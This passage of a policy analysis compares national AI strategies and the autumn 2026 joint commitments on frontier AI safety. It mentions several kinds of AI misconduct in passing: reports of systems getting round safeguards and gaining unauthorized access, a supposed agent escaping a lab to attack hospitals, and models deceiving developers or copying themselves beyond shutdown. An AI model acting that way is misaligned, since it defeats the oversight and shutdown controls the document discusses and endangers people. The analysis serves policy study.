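The 2025 plan may differ from Bletchley because ministers had come to care less about shared risk, or because they cared as much as before but left it to diplomats and the institute.

The UK government (2025) called its support for the AI industry "a marked move from the previous government's approach" when it adopted Clifford's plan. In his foreword, Kyle puts British leadership on safety in the past ("as we have done on AI safety") and leadership on opportunities in the future. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree how far rules should go. The 2021 strategy was also a plan for growth and included a sentence on frontier risk, so a growth plan did not have to leave the subject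 out, as Clifford's did.

Clifford, however, could rely on a specialist institute, which the Office for AI did not have in 2021. He recommended that the institute grow, and it kept its work on frontier models after it was renamed. The government had also published analysis of these risks elsewhere, including a paper that sets out five scenarios for AI in 2030 and lists geopolitics among the uncertainties that will shape them.

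Both explanations are probably partly right, since specialists kept working on frontier risk while ministers gave more attention to growth. The institute's budget and access to models between February 2025 and mid-2026 would help show which mattered more. If either shrank while spending on AI companies rose, that would suggest a change of priority. The extra money of October 2026 is weaker evidence about 2025, because by then Britain had a new prime minister and the models were much more capable.

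Drafts from the Paris negotiations would also help test the official explanation for the refusal. The explanation is credible if British diplomats proposed stronger language on security and the hosts rejected it, but it looks like an excuse if they raised no objection until they learned that Washington would not sign.

The best test of this division of labor is a conflict between growth and safety. Suppose the institute finds that a model can help people make a pathogen, and the company behind it is about to build a large data center in Britain. For the division to work, somebody must have the authority to delay the release or the deal. If the institute can only give advice, the officials responsible for growth can ignore it. Burnham has announced that he will chair a cabinet committee on AI covering both the opportunities and the risks. The committee could make such decisions, but the government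 has not yet said what findings would lead it to stop a project.

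## Canada, Japan, South Korea and India

Canada, Japan, South Korea and India all depend heavily on frontier models and AI chips from other countries. A foreign government could cut off their access, or a foreign developer could build something that harms people everywhere. Canada and Japan plan mostly for losing access. South Korea mainly aims to become one of the top three AI powers, while India has used diplomacy largely to spread the benefits of AI.

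### Canada's six pillars

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's new strategy, "AI for All", on June 4, 2026. The launch statement from the Prime Minister of Canada describes "a global race to secure the talent, infrastructure, and innovation" of the future, and admits that Canada is among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale. The full text, Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), has six pillars:

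- **Protection:** new privacy and online safety laws, and more money for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.
- **Skills:** free AI training, and work placements for young people.
- **Prosperity:** wider use of AI in small companies and public services.
- **A sovereign foundation:** a public supercomputer and data centers under Canadian control.
- **Canadian champions:** capital and government contracts for Canada's AI companies.
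- **Alliances:** shared technology and standards with trusted countries.

For infrastructure, Canada's government takes a "build-partner-buy" approach. It will build key capabilities at home when possible, and otherwise work with trusted allies or buy existing products. The order matters because each step gives foreigners more control. Canada can keep its own data center running during a trade dispute, but it needs an ally's consent to use a shared one. If it rents one from an American company, the company may have to switch it off if the US government orders it to.

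Even so, Canada will have to buy a lot from abroad. The government cites an estimate that Canadian businesses will need 5.5 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. The partnerships it is finalizing would supply 850 megawatts by then, or about 15%. It expects hyperscalers (giant, mostly American cloud companies) to provide much of the rest. Factories abroad make nearly all the chips.

The government also wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI by 2034, up from about 12%. If companies adopt AI faster than Canadian suppliers can grow, Canada will at first become more dependent on foreign models.

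### Which foreign behavior Canada plans for

The strategy's clearest forecast about foreign governments is that one of them might cut off Canada's access to AI infrastructure. The government wants infrastructure that can't be restricted or withdrawn "at the discretion of a foreign government", and it warns that dependence on foreign models can give others leverage. These warnings take up only a few sentences, but they help explain much of the plan. The pillars on infrastructure, champions and alliances fill 19 of its 50 pages, and most of their measures would give Canadians an alternative to foreign suppliers.

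Canada's strategy gives much less space to the danger that a foreign developer builds something unsafe. The government promises to work with frontier AI companies and international partners to protect Canadians from "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". The strategy also describes LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal founded by Yoshua Bengio, which is developing AI to oversee other companies' AI agents. It doesn't discuss what Canada would do if a laboratory abroad lost control of a model.

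The budget is similarly uneven. The strategy adds C$700 million to help smaller companies use Canadian computing power and sets up a C$500 million fund to invest in technology companies. The AI Safety Institute gets C$50 million, the same amount as a program that helps artists and other creators use AI.

The institute will use that money to track emerging risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of AI models. This role is wider than before and could help Canada discover that a foreign model is dangerous. But the strategy doesn't require developers to give the institute access to their models, and it doesn't set out what would happen after a bad result.

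According to the strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. The government cites this figure as a sign of low trust, which it considers one of the main obstacles to adoption, but it doesn't discuss whether the concern is justified.

A second supplier protects Canada if the first one cuts it off, but not if there is an accident in California or Hangzhou. To reduce that risk, Canada, like Britain, would need some influence over American and Chinese laboratories. Yet the strategy never mentions China, and it mentions the United States only as a place where farmers use Canadian software and as an example of a government that takes stakes in technology companies. Canada has since joined a September 2026 international call and the November 2026 Paris Declaration, but the strategy contains no safety offer to either power.

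### The cutoff of June 2026

Eight days after the launch, the US government took the kind of action the strategy had warned about, issuing a directive that made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models. Canadians lost access along with everyone else. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the directive covered any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

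Carney concluded that Canada had to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He also said that nobody had done anything wrong. Politicians in Britain, France and the Netherlands also called for more control over access to frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

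Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) pointed out that the order could discourage foreign governments from building on American AI, which would undermine the White House's goal of exporting it. American chip controls give China a similar reason to make its own chips.

The American order was about national security. Anthropic had already limited access to the stronger of the two models because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. But Carney and other foreign leaders responded mainly to the loss of supply. If Washington withdraws a model because it is too dangerous for anyone to use, allies with good substitutes may switch to them, and the substitutes may have the same dangerous abilities.

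### The alliance with Germany

Canada's main way to reduce its dependence is the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which it launched with Germany in February 2026. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists secure computing, research, commercialization and skills as the main areas of cooperation, and work on AI that is safe by design only as a possible future area. The government went further in its June strategy, saying the alliance would bring "similar approaches to safety and security" and shared standards for evaluating AI.

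The two governments then funded safety work, committing C$300 million to LawZero in September 2026 (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). This is six times what the strategy gave the AI Safety Institute. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and secure computing power in Canada. Its main project, "Scientist AI", would monitor AI agents and stop them from doing harm.

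If LawZero succeeds and shares its methods, laboratories everywhere could use them, including in countries that paid nothing. Canada and Germany are therefore helping to fund something close to a public good. But American and Chinese laboratories would still have to choose to use the methods, and neither the strategy nor the announcement explains what would persuade them to do so if LawZero's system made their agents slower or more expensive.

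Most of the alliance's other work is industrial. In June, Canada and Germany agreed to cooperate on chips (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany strengthen industrial partnership to build resilient semiconductor supply chains*, 2026). The Toronto company Cohere agreed in September to merge with Germany's Aleph Alpha. In October, the Canadian government said it would buy a stake in Cohere (AFP, *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty*, 2026). The next day, McLauchlan reported that Canada would join Europe's supercomputing program (*Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, 2026).

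Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) describes a session on cooperation among "tech middle powers" at a Berlin summit in November. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, also discussed improving AI safety through common standards, but they announced no shared test or limit.

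Canada's strategy doesn't address how the US government might react to it. More than 70% of Canadian exports go to the United States, and the trade agreement between the two countries and Mexico was up for renewal in 2026. American negotiators could demand that Canada keep buying American cloud services in return for better trade terms.

### Japan: becoming hard to replace

Japan's cabinet adopted the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on December 23, 2025, and replaced it less than seven months later. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reported that the first plan warned that Japan lagged behind even countries with smaller economies, and that the gap was growing every year. A draft called for doubling the staff of the body that checks AI safety, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

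The current version, the Government of Japan's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is dated July 14, 2026. It reports that investment is accelerating in the United States and China "amid intensifying development competition", and that Japan's gap with other growing countries widened again in 2025. The plan focuses on industry-specific AI and robots, areas where the government believes Japanese companies have good data and experience.

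Like Canada, Japan wants to avoid depending too much on any one country or company. The government can choose among models from different suppliers for its own AI system, which 180,000 officials use. This protection costs less than building a frontier model. If one supplier withdraws, officials can switch to another, unless both are American and the same order covers both.

Japan's second aim is "strategic indispensability". The government wants other countries to need Japanese chips, chipmaking equipment, materials and data so much that Japan gains negotiating power. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) notes that the first plan already contained this idea. The aim implies a forecast that foreign governments will treat Japan better if losing it as a supplier would hurt them. Canada's strategy has no comparable idea for changing foreign governments' choices, apart from offering buyers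 an alternative.

The forecast is vague because the Japanese government doesn't specify which country it expects to influence or what it might ask for. Other states may also respond by making the same parts themselves, just as Japan wants to rely less on other states.

Japan's second AI plan describes AI agents that could find weaknesses in computer systems and attack them without human help. It calls international governance "essential" because AI operates across borders. The Government of Japan's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) lists measures including better model testing at Japan's AI Safety Institute, work with similar institutes abroad, a global AI summit in Japan and "crisis-time information sharing". Sharing information could be very useful if a model developed in one country started causing damage in another, but the summary doesn't specify whether foreign governments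 would receive it.

The table applies the five questions to Canada's strategy and to the main aims and safety measures of Japan's second plan.

| Does the plan cover... | Canada | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Other states' choices?** | In part. A foreign government may withdraw access, and allies may join the alliance. | In part. Japan should be able to manage without any one country. |
| **2. Their reactions?** | Barely. It expects buyers to welcome an alternative, but has no forecast for Washington. | By implication. Countries that need Japan will have to bargain with it. |
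| **3. Spillovers?** | Yes, for foreign systems that affect Canadians, but little on harm from Canadian AI abroad. | Yes. AI operates across borders. |
| **4. Shared frontier risks?** | Briefly, through cyber threats and LawZero's research. | In part, for cyberattacks by AI agents. |
| **5. Means of coordination?** | Shared evaluation standards with allies, without conditions or deadlines. | Joint work among safety institutes, a summit and possibly crisis warnings. |

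### South Korea: competing for third place

A presidential committee published a draft of South Korea's action plan in December 2025. The plan aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. This goal is a ranking, like the made-up pledge to move from fifth place to third, which fails the first of the five questions. Whether South Korea meets it depends partly on how fast other countries improve, as with Germany's 2030 target.

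The United States and China are very likely to hold the top two places in AI, so South Korea is competing for third with countries such as Britain, France, Canada and Japan. These countries are also its natural partners for common safety rules, but such rules are harder to agree on if each government worries that a rule will keep it out of third place.

The South Korean government is paying for Korean foundation models and wants far more computing power in the country. It started by funding five teams and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. But in October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 advanced chips to the government and South Korean companies, so the country's own models may end up running on American hardware.

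South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets safety duties for models whose training took at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. It also requires large foreign providers to appoint a representative in South Korea. South Korea and Britain hosted an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their safety institutes.

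### India: a summit for sharing the benefits

India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the country's IT ministry released in November 2025, offer advice on managing risks rather than a full plan for industry. They give innovation priority over restraint, other things being equal, and describe a separate AI law as unnecessary for now. They also propose a national database of AI incidents and give India's AI Safety Institute a role in research, testing and work with foreign counterparts.

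India's guidelines list loss of control among the risks of AI and mention that geopolitical instability and a small number of dominant companies could disrupt the supply of AI. But their remedies are mostly domestic, such as human oversight and voluntary measures by companies. The guidelines don't predict how another government would respond to Indian policy.

India had a chance to raise these risks with other governments in February 2026, when it hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration focuses mainly on sharing AI's benefits, with voluntary projects to widen access to AI and exchange tools for making it trustworthy. Like the Bletchley Declaration, it commits no government to a specific safety measure.

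The United States had refused to sign the Paris declaration a year earlier. India's success suggests that a middle power can get the United States and China to sign the same text, but perhaps only if it requires very little of them.

### Does sovereign AI solve a shared problem?

*Sovereign AI* is AI that a country can run, change and govern under its own laws, and that no foreign government or company can take away. Countries can have it to different degrees. A government might run a downloaded American or Chinese model on its own machines. This would protect the government from a sudden cutoff but wouldn't guarantee access to the next version. Hardly any country could make everything AI requires by itself. Japan's plan mentions a supply chain that runs "from minerals to software" and calls for sharing the work with like-minded countries.

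Sovereign AI could solve the problem of scale. Canada and Germany could do more by combining their money, researchers and customers, but each government also wants the jobs and data centers at home. EU members that share supercomputers face the same collective-action problem.

In its AI strategy, Canada's government wants allies to pool their purchasing power and open their public contracts to Canadian companies, but also plans to use its "Buy Canadian" policy to favor domestic ones, much as the European Commission wants to favor European suppliers. If every ally buys at home first, each national company will have a small market, and none may grow large enough to offer a real alternative. The merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha partly solves this problem because the Canadian and German governments can now support the same company.

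More sovereign AI could make shared safety risks worse. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that the merged company is meant to rival OpenAI and Anthropic. Another strong competitor would give existing laboratories one more reason to hurry. It would also add another place where an accident could happen, and a limit on frontier AI might need the consent of one more government.

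The size of this effect depends on how close the new company gets to the frontier. Cohere concentrates on models for businesses and governments, and a developer that stays well behind the leaders puts little pressure on them to skip safety tests. The risk grows if the policy succeeds and several middle powers have frontier labs.

Sovereign AI can also support safety. A country with its own experts and computing power can test foreign models instead of relying on the developer's claims, and it can more easily refuse an unsafe model if it has an adequate substitute. A government could get most of these benefits without trying to build the world's most capable model.

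### What smaller states can achieve together

Supporters of cooperation among middle powers argue that these countries are too important to ignore when they act together. Canada's government writes in its strategy that a "coalition of aligned democracies" could offer a credible alternative to the companies that dominate AI. If Canada accounted for 3% of a developer's sales and required a safety test the developer disliked, the developer might leave Canada. If countries with 30% of its sales required the same test, leaving would cost ten times as much, and the developer would probably comply.

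South Korea and Japan also make things the leading powers need. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used in advanced AI chips, and Japanese companies supply important chipmaking materials and equipment. Outside this group, a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines. The US government worries that allies will sell what its export controls stop American companies from selling, which shows how much it relies on such countries.

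Skeptics can reply that middle powers lack the means to influence Washington or Beijing. The June cutoff supports this view, since the order applied equally to citizens of allied countries. Policy Magazine's *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban* concludes that even trusted allies can't assume uninterrupted access to frontier AI. It adds that many countries lack the resources to build frontier models and could permanently remain consumers of other countries' AI.

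Using the chip supply chain as leverage would also be difficult. A country that withholds memory chips or chipmaking machines loses sales, and Washington could reward the first member of a coalition to give in. Japan and South Korea also rely on the United States for their defense. Allies already use much of their leverage against China by restricting sales of advanced chipmaking equipment. They could offer to relax those restrictions in return for safety commitments, but Washington would almost certainly object.

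Middle powers disagree about how close to stay to the United States. Japan, South Korea and India signed the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in November, but Canada and Germany did not.

The skeptics are probably right about limits on frontier training, since the United States and China would have to accept them. The case for cooperation is stronger where middle powers can put pressure on companies that want to sell to them. These countries could agree on common tests, require developers to report incidents and share warnings with one another. Like the EU's AI Act, such rules would largely miss models that a laboratory or army uses only internally.

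A conditional commitment could make such cooperation less risky for each member. For example, governments could promise to buy only models that pass a common safety test, starting once countries with a quarter of the market have joined. No government would then have to give up a useful model alone. Canada's strategy includes shared evaluation standards and pooled purchasing, but it doesn't require purchased models to pass a test.

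## The joint commitments of autumn 2026

Between September and November 2026, governments made three joint statements on frontier AI, and each covers dangers that most of the signers' own strategies leave out. Leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing. The United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. In Paris, nine governments and nine companies promised common evaluations and ways to shut models down. None of the three statements contains a conditional commitment. Neither the United States nor China signed either of the other two statements.

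| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | US-China dialogue | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What do the parties promise?** | Nothing specific. They make requests of companies, governments and UN members. | To keep talking and set up an incident channel | Common evaluations, published findings and shutdown mechanisms |
| **Is it conditional on others?** | No | Both sides take part, but neither has published any conditions. | No |
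| **How could others verify it?** | The signers suggest a future institution that could help. | Neither side has announced a method. | Through national authorities and some independent evaluation |
| **Who is missing?** | The United States and China, among others | Every other country | The United States, China, Germany, Google and Meta, among others |

### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21, 2026. It listed 22 signatories that day and remained open to others. The initial signatories came from the European Commission and from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime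 minister both signed.

The Bletchley Declaration had warned in 2023 about what AI might do. The leaders who signed the new call described things that had already happened: AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests, exploited vulnerabilities and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems". They made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
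2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Companies can test their own models, but only governments can require their competitors to do the same, and the signers did not promise to impose that requirement. The EU had already gone some way toward mandatory testing with the AI Act, so Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was partly asking the rest of the world to catch up with European law.

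The proposed institution is the most ambitious idea in the call. If governments agreed, for example, to meet whenever a model could do a month of AI research without human help, they would need a test for this ability. Laboratories would also have to report the results for unreleased models, or governments might hear about the model only when it went on sale. The signers did not suggest any thresholds or a duty to report, and they asked UN members only to "explore" the idea.

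Because the signers promised nothing specific, not even on condition that others did the same, there is little to verify.

The most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, and neither country's leader signed. The leaders of Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were also missing from the September 21 list. The leaders who did sign accepted the same description of the danger, although their governments had quite different ties to the United States and China. Kazakhstan had joined China's new AI organization, WAICO, in July, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates would sign the American-led San Francisco Declaration in November.

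Several signatories had said much less about it in their own plans, including the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan and Canada's strategy. Signing the call did not necessarily change a government's priorities. Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed for Germany in September, but the main aims of his government's November plan were still national.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

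Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start a US-China dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Officials held the first session in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Including the dialogue in the trade talks gave it regular meetings and senior officials, but it could also make talks about AI accidents depend on how well the two sides get along over tariffs.

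Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. The two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents, but they published separate accounts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
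| **Status** | The two countries "established" it. | The two sides agreed on its establishment. |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Purpose of the channel** | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording (Zhao, 2026, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, "Foreign Ministry spokesperson answers questions on AI"). Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The difference probably has little practical effect, because the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. It would matter only if American officials took the name literally and stopped reporting accidents with less advanced models.

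Neither account defines an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, the public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

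A working channel could be valuable. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a Chinese laboratory and breaks into American hospitals' computers. American investigators might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Beijing could prevent retaliation and help the hospitals stop the agent. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Washington would want evidence, such as the laboratory's records, and the two sides have not announced any way to provide it. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet about an accident, since a warning would show its rival what its models can do and how its safeguards failed.

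The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which could help if an AI accident looked like an act of war. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management showed an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

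The channel was a change in US policy, since America's AI Action Plan does not provide for warning China about accidents. China's plan for global AI governance had proposed sharing information about threats, but did not specify who must report, to whom, or how soon. The September agreement names a recipient but still does not specify who must report or how soon.

China still preferred to govern AI through the UN. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reported that on September 28 a journalist asked whether Beijing was moving from broad multilateral rules toward the narrower American approach of security warnings between particular countries. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

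### The November round

In a speech in New York on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue with China to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reported that the two countries would share testing methods through the new dialogue.

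This was another departure from the Action Plan, which recommends that American officials test Chinese models but never proposes comparing tests with China. But Bessent was only describing what he hoped to discuss. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

There is no public confirmation that a separate November round took place. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) had announced one for that month. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and five days later Gilad Abiri still described the next session as scheduled for November in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). The two governments may count the leaders' discussion in Shenzhen as the round, but they have not published an agreed test, a definition of an incident or a procedure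 for alerts.

The only new agreement Bessent reported was on military AI. On November 20 he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

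It is unclear how much broader the agreement is, because Bessent first said it covered "any military decisions" and then "major military actions". The second version would allow an AI system to act alone in smaller operations, such as shooting down a drone. According to a Caixin headline about the meeting, Xi said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The headline does not mention the military.

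Verification would be very hard. An officer who approves a hundred AI-selected targets in an hour is "involved" in some sense, and a foreign inspector would need access to secret command systems to find out how carefully the officer reviewed them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

The two countries kept competing while they talked. American restrictions on rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict with the military agreement, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". That may be true of a rule that binds both armies equally, but it would be harder to claim about a rule that delayed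 the release of new models, because the company with the better model would lose more from waiting.

Abiri argues that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. Trump and Xi could take this up in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The Paris Declaration

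Leaders and chief executives signed the most detailed of the three texts in Paris on November 9. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the signatory governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The signatory companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Élysée, the French presidency, published the text under a softer title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

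| Area | What the signers promise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluation and risk management** | A common framework for frontier models, a public repository, and publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Which tests to use, and which results should stop a release |
| **Responsibility** | Compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize. Developers will disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms. | How strict the standards must be, and when a developer has to shut a model down |
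| **Information sharing and early warning** | To work on alert systems, and to give whistleblowers secure channels | Which incidents to report, how soon, and whether governments need a new mechanism for cooperating |

The signers want the common framework to cover dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". They also recognize the value of sharing timely information about "AI control incidents".

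The shutdown promise covers models during training and internal use, which the EU's AI Act largely doesn't cover. If a model starts to deceive its developers before release, the company should have a way to pause or stop it. The promise applies only to operations within the developer's control, so it excludes models that have copied themselves to someone else's servers and models whose weights have been stolen. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, since anyone who downloads one can try to remove its safeguards. The developers acknowledge this risk but don't promise a specific remedy.

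Much of the rest is voluntary. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, which gives them a lot of room to refuse. Governments "recognize the need" for laws on who pays when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders, but don't commit to passing any. The text sets no deadlines or penalties.

Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to comply strictly with safety standards commits them only to what those standards require. Both companies are American, and the US testing framework of June 2026 is formally voluntary. The promise will mean more in the EU, where the AI Act already binds them.

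Outsiders could at least check some of the commitments. If the signers have created no public repository by the end of 2027, for example, critics can say so. Outsiders could also check whether findings are in a standard format. That format would let a government compare models from several companies without testing each one itself, which would be especially useful to a country like Sierra Leone.

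Five of the nine governments had also signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. The United States and China again did not sign, and this time neither did Germany or the European Commission. South Korea and India signed neither text. Google, Meta and all Chinese developers are also missing from the declaration. Their absence could weaken the promises of the companies that did sign. If Anthropic publishes an embarrassing finding about its model, a customer might switch to Google, and Anthropic's duty under the declaration applies whether or not Google publishes its own findings.

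The declaration fills gaps in several governments' national plans. Canada's strategy does not require developers to give its AI Safety Institute access to their models. Cohere, OpenAI and others have now told the Canadian government that they will support independent evaluation, at least where they consider it appropriate. The summary of Japan's second plan promises "crisis-time information sharing" without mentioning foreign recipients, whereas the declaration refers to sharing between governments. None of the main aims of France's plan addresses shared frontier risk.

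Britain rejected the Paris summit declaration of February 2025, officially because the text neglected national security. Its decision to sign the autumn 2026 commitments, which name specific weapons risks and loss of control, is some evidence for that explanation, especially since the United States did not sign. However, Britain had a new prime minister by then, which could also explain the change.

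### Two United Nations meetings

The UN Security Council met to discuss AI on September 23, while Xi was in Washington. The Paris signers list this meeting among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation, but attribute no decision to it.

On November 23, Barbados and the UN hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. It is not clear that the summit produced any commitment. Its main documented contribution was advice that the UN's scientific panel on AI published the day before for countries that cannot build frontier models. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel said these countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or develop smaller ones for particular tasks. The panel called this a way to achieve sovereign AI and to "sidestep many AI risks".

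The advice makes sense for risks from a country's own use of AI. A small model that reads X-rays in Bridgetown, for example, is unlikely to escape human control. But the advice does not address accidents in foreign laboratories. The panel also called for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment, but those depend mainly on governments and companies in other countries.

### The employees' letter on pacing

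Some people who build frontier models had asked for more than any of these agreements contain. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

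An international effort to slow AI development would spare companies and countries from having to slow down alone, but it requires a way to measure how fast each participant is progressing and to detect any that secretly keeps going.

The autumn agreements contain parts of such a system. A company that builds the shutdown mechanisms promised in Paris can pause its own training run. The institution that Finland and Norway want governments to explore could enable verification and convene states when AI crosses a threshold. The US-China channel lets the two leading AI powers contact each other in an emergency. But nobody agreed on what should trigger a joint slowdown or how long it should last. The US government, to which the employees had addressed their letter, signed neither of the wider texts.

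## What the strategies have in common and where they differ

In their AI strategies, governments write most about the countries they buy from, sell to or want to overtake. Few predict how other governments would react to their own measures, and none promises to hold back if a rival does the same.

| Plan | Other states' choices? | Their reactions? | Spillovers? | Shared frontier risks? | Means of coordination? |
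|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States 2025, on allies and undecided countries** | Yes | Yes | Very little | By implication, for pathogens | Export controls, with one general aim on safety |
| **United States 2025, on China** | Barely | Only evasion | Harm to Americans | No | None |
| **China, domestic plans** | Barely | No | Harm from foreign controls, benefits of Chinese AI | Briefly | Support for the UN and WAICO |
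| **China, texts for foreign governments** | In part | No | Mostly benefits | In general terms | Several mechanisms, no deadlines |
| **European Commission 2025** | Barely | No | Dependence on others | No | Detailed inside Europe, vague outside |
| **France and Germany, main aims** | In part | No | Dependence on others | No | A summit in France, national aims in Germany |
| **United Kingdom 2025** | In part | No | In part | No | Shared computing |
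| **Canada 2026** | In part | Barely | Harm to Canadians | Briefly | Shared testing standards with allies |
| **Japan 2026** | In part | By implication | Yes | In part | Safety institutes, a summit, possibly crisis warnings |

South Korea and India fit this table less well, because South Korea mainly aims for a ranking and India's guidelines are not a full plan for industry. But India's guidelines list loss of control as a danger, unlike the British and European growth plans of the same year.

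### The patterns and their exceptions

Very few plans forecast how other countries will react, and those forecasts are about trade. The White House considers how foreign buyers and allies would respond to its export policies, and Japan assumes that governments will bargain with a country they need. No plan contains a similar forecast about safety, such as whether a rival would cut its testing if it saw others speeding up.

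Governments mostly discuss spillovers from abroad. China also discusses its effects on other countries, but mainly the good that Chinese AI could do. So if a company in one country releases a model that criminals use in another, the harm is likely to appear only in the plan of the country where it occurs, although the developer's government has more power to prevent it.

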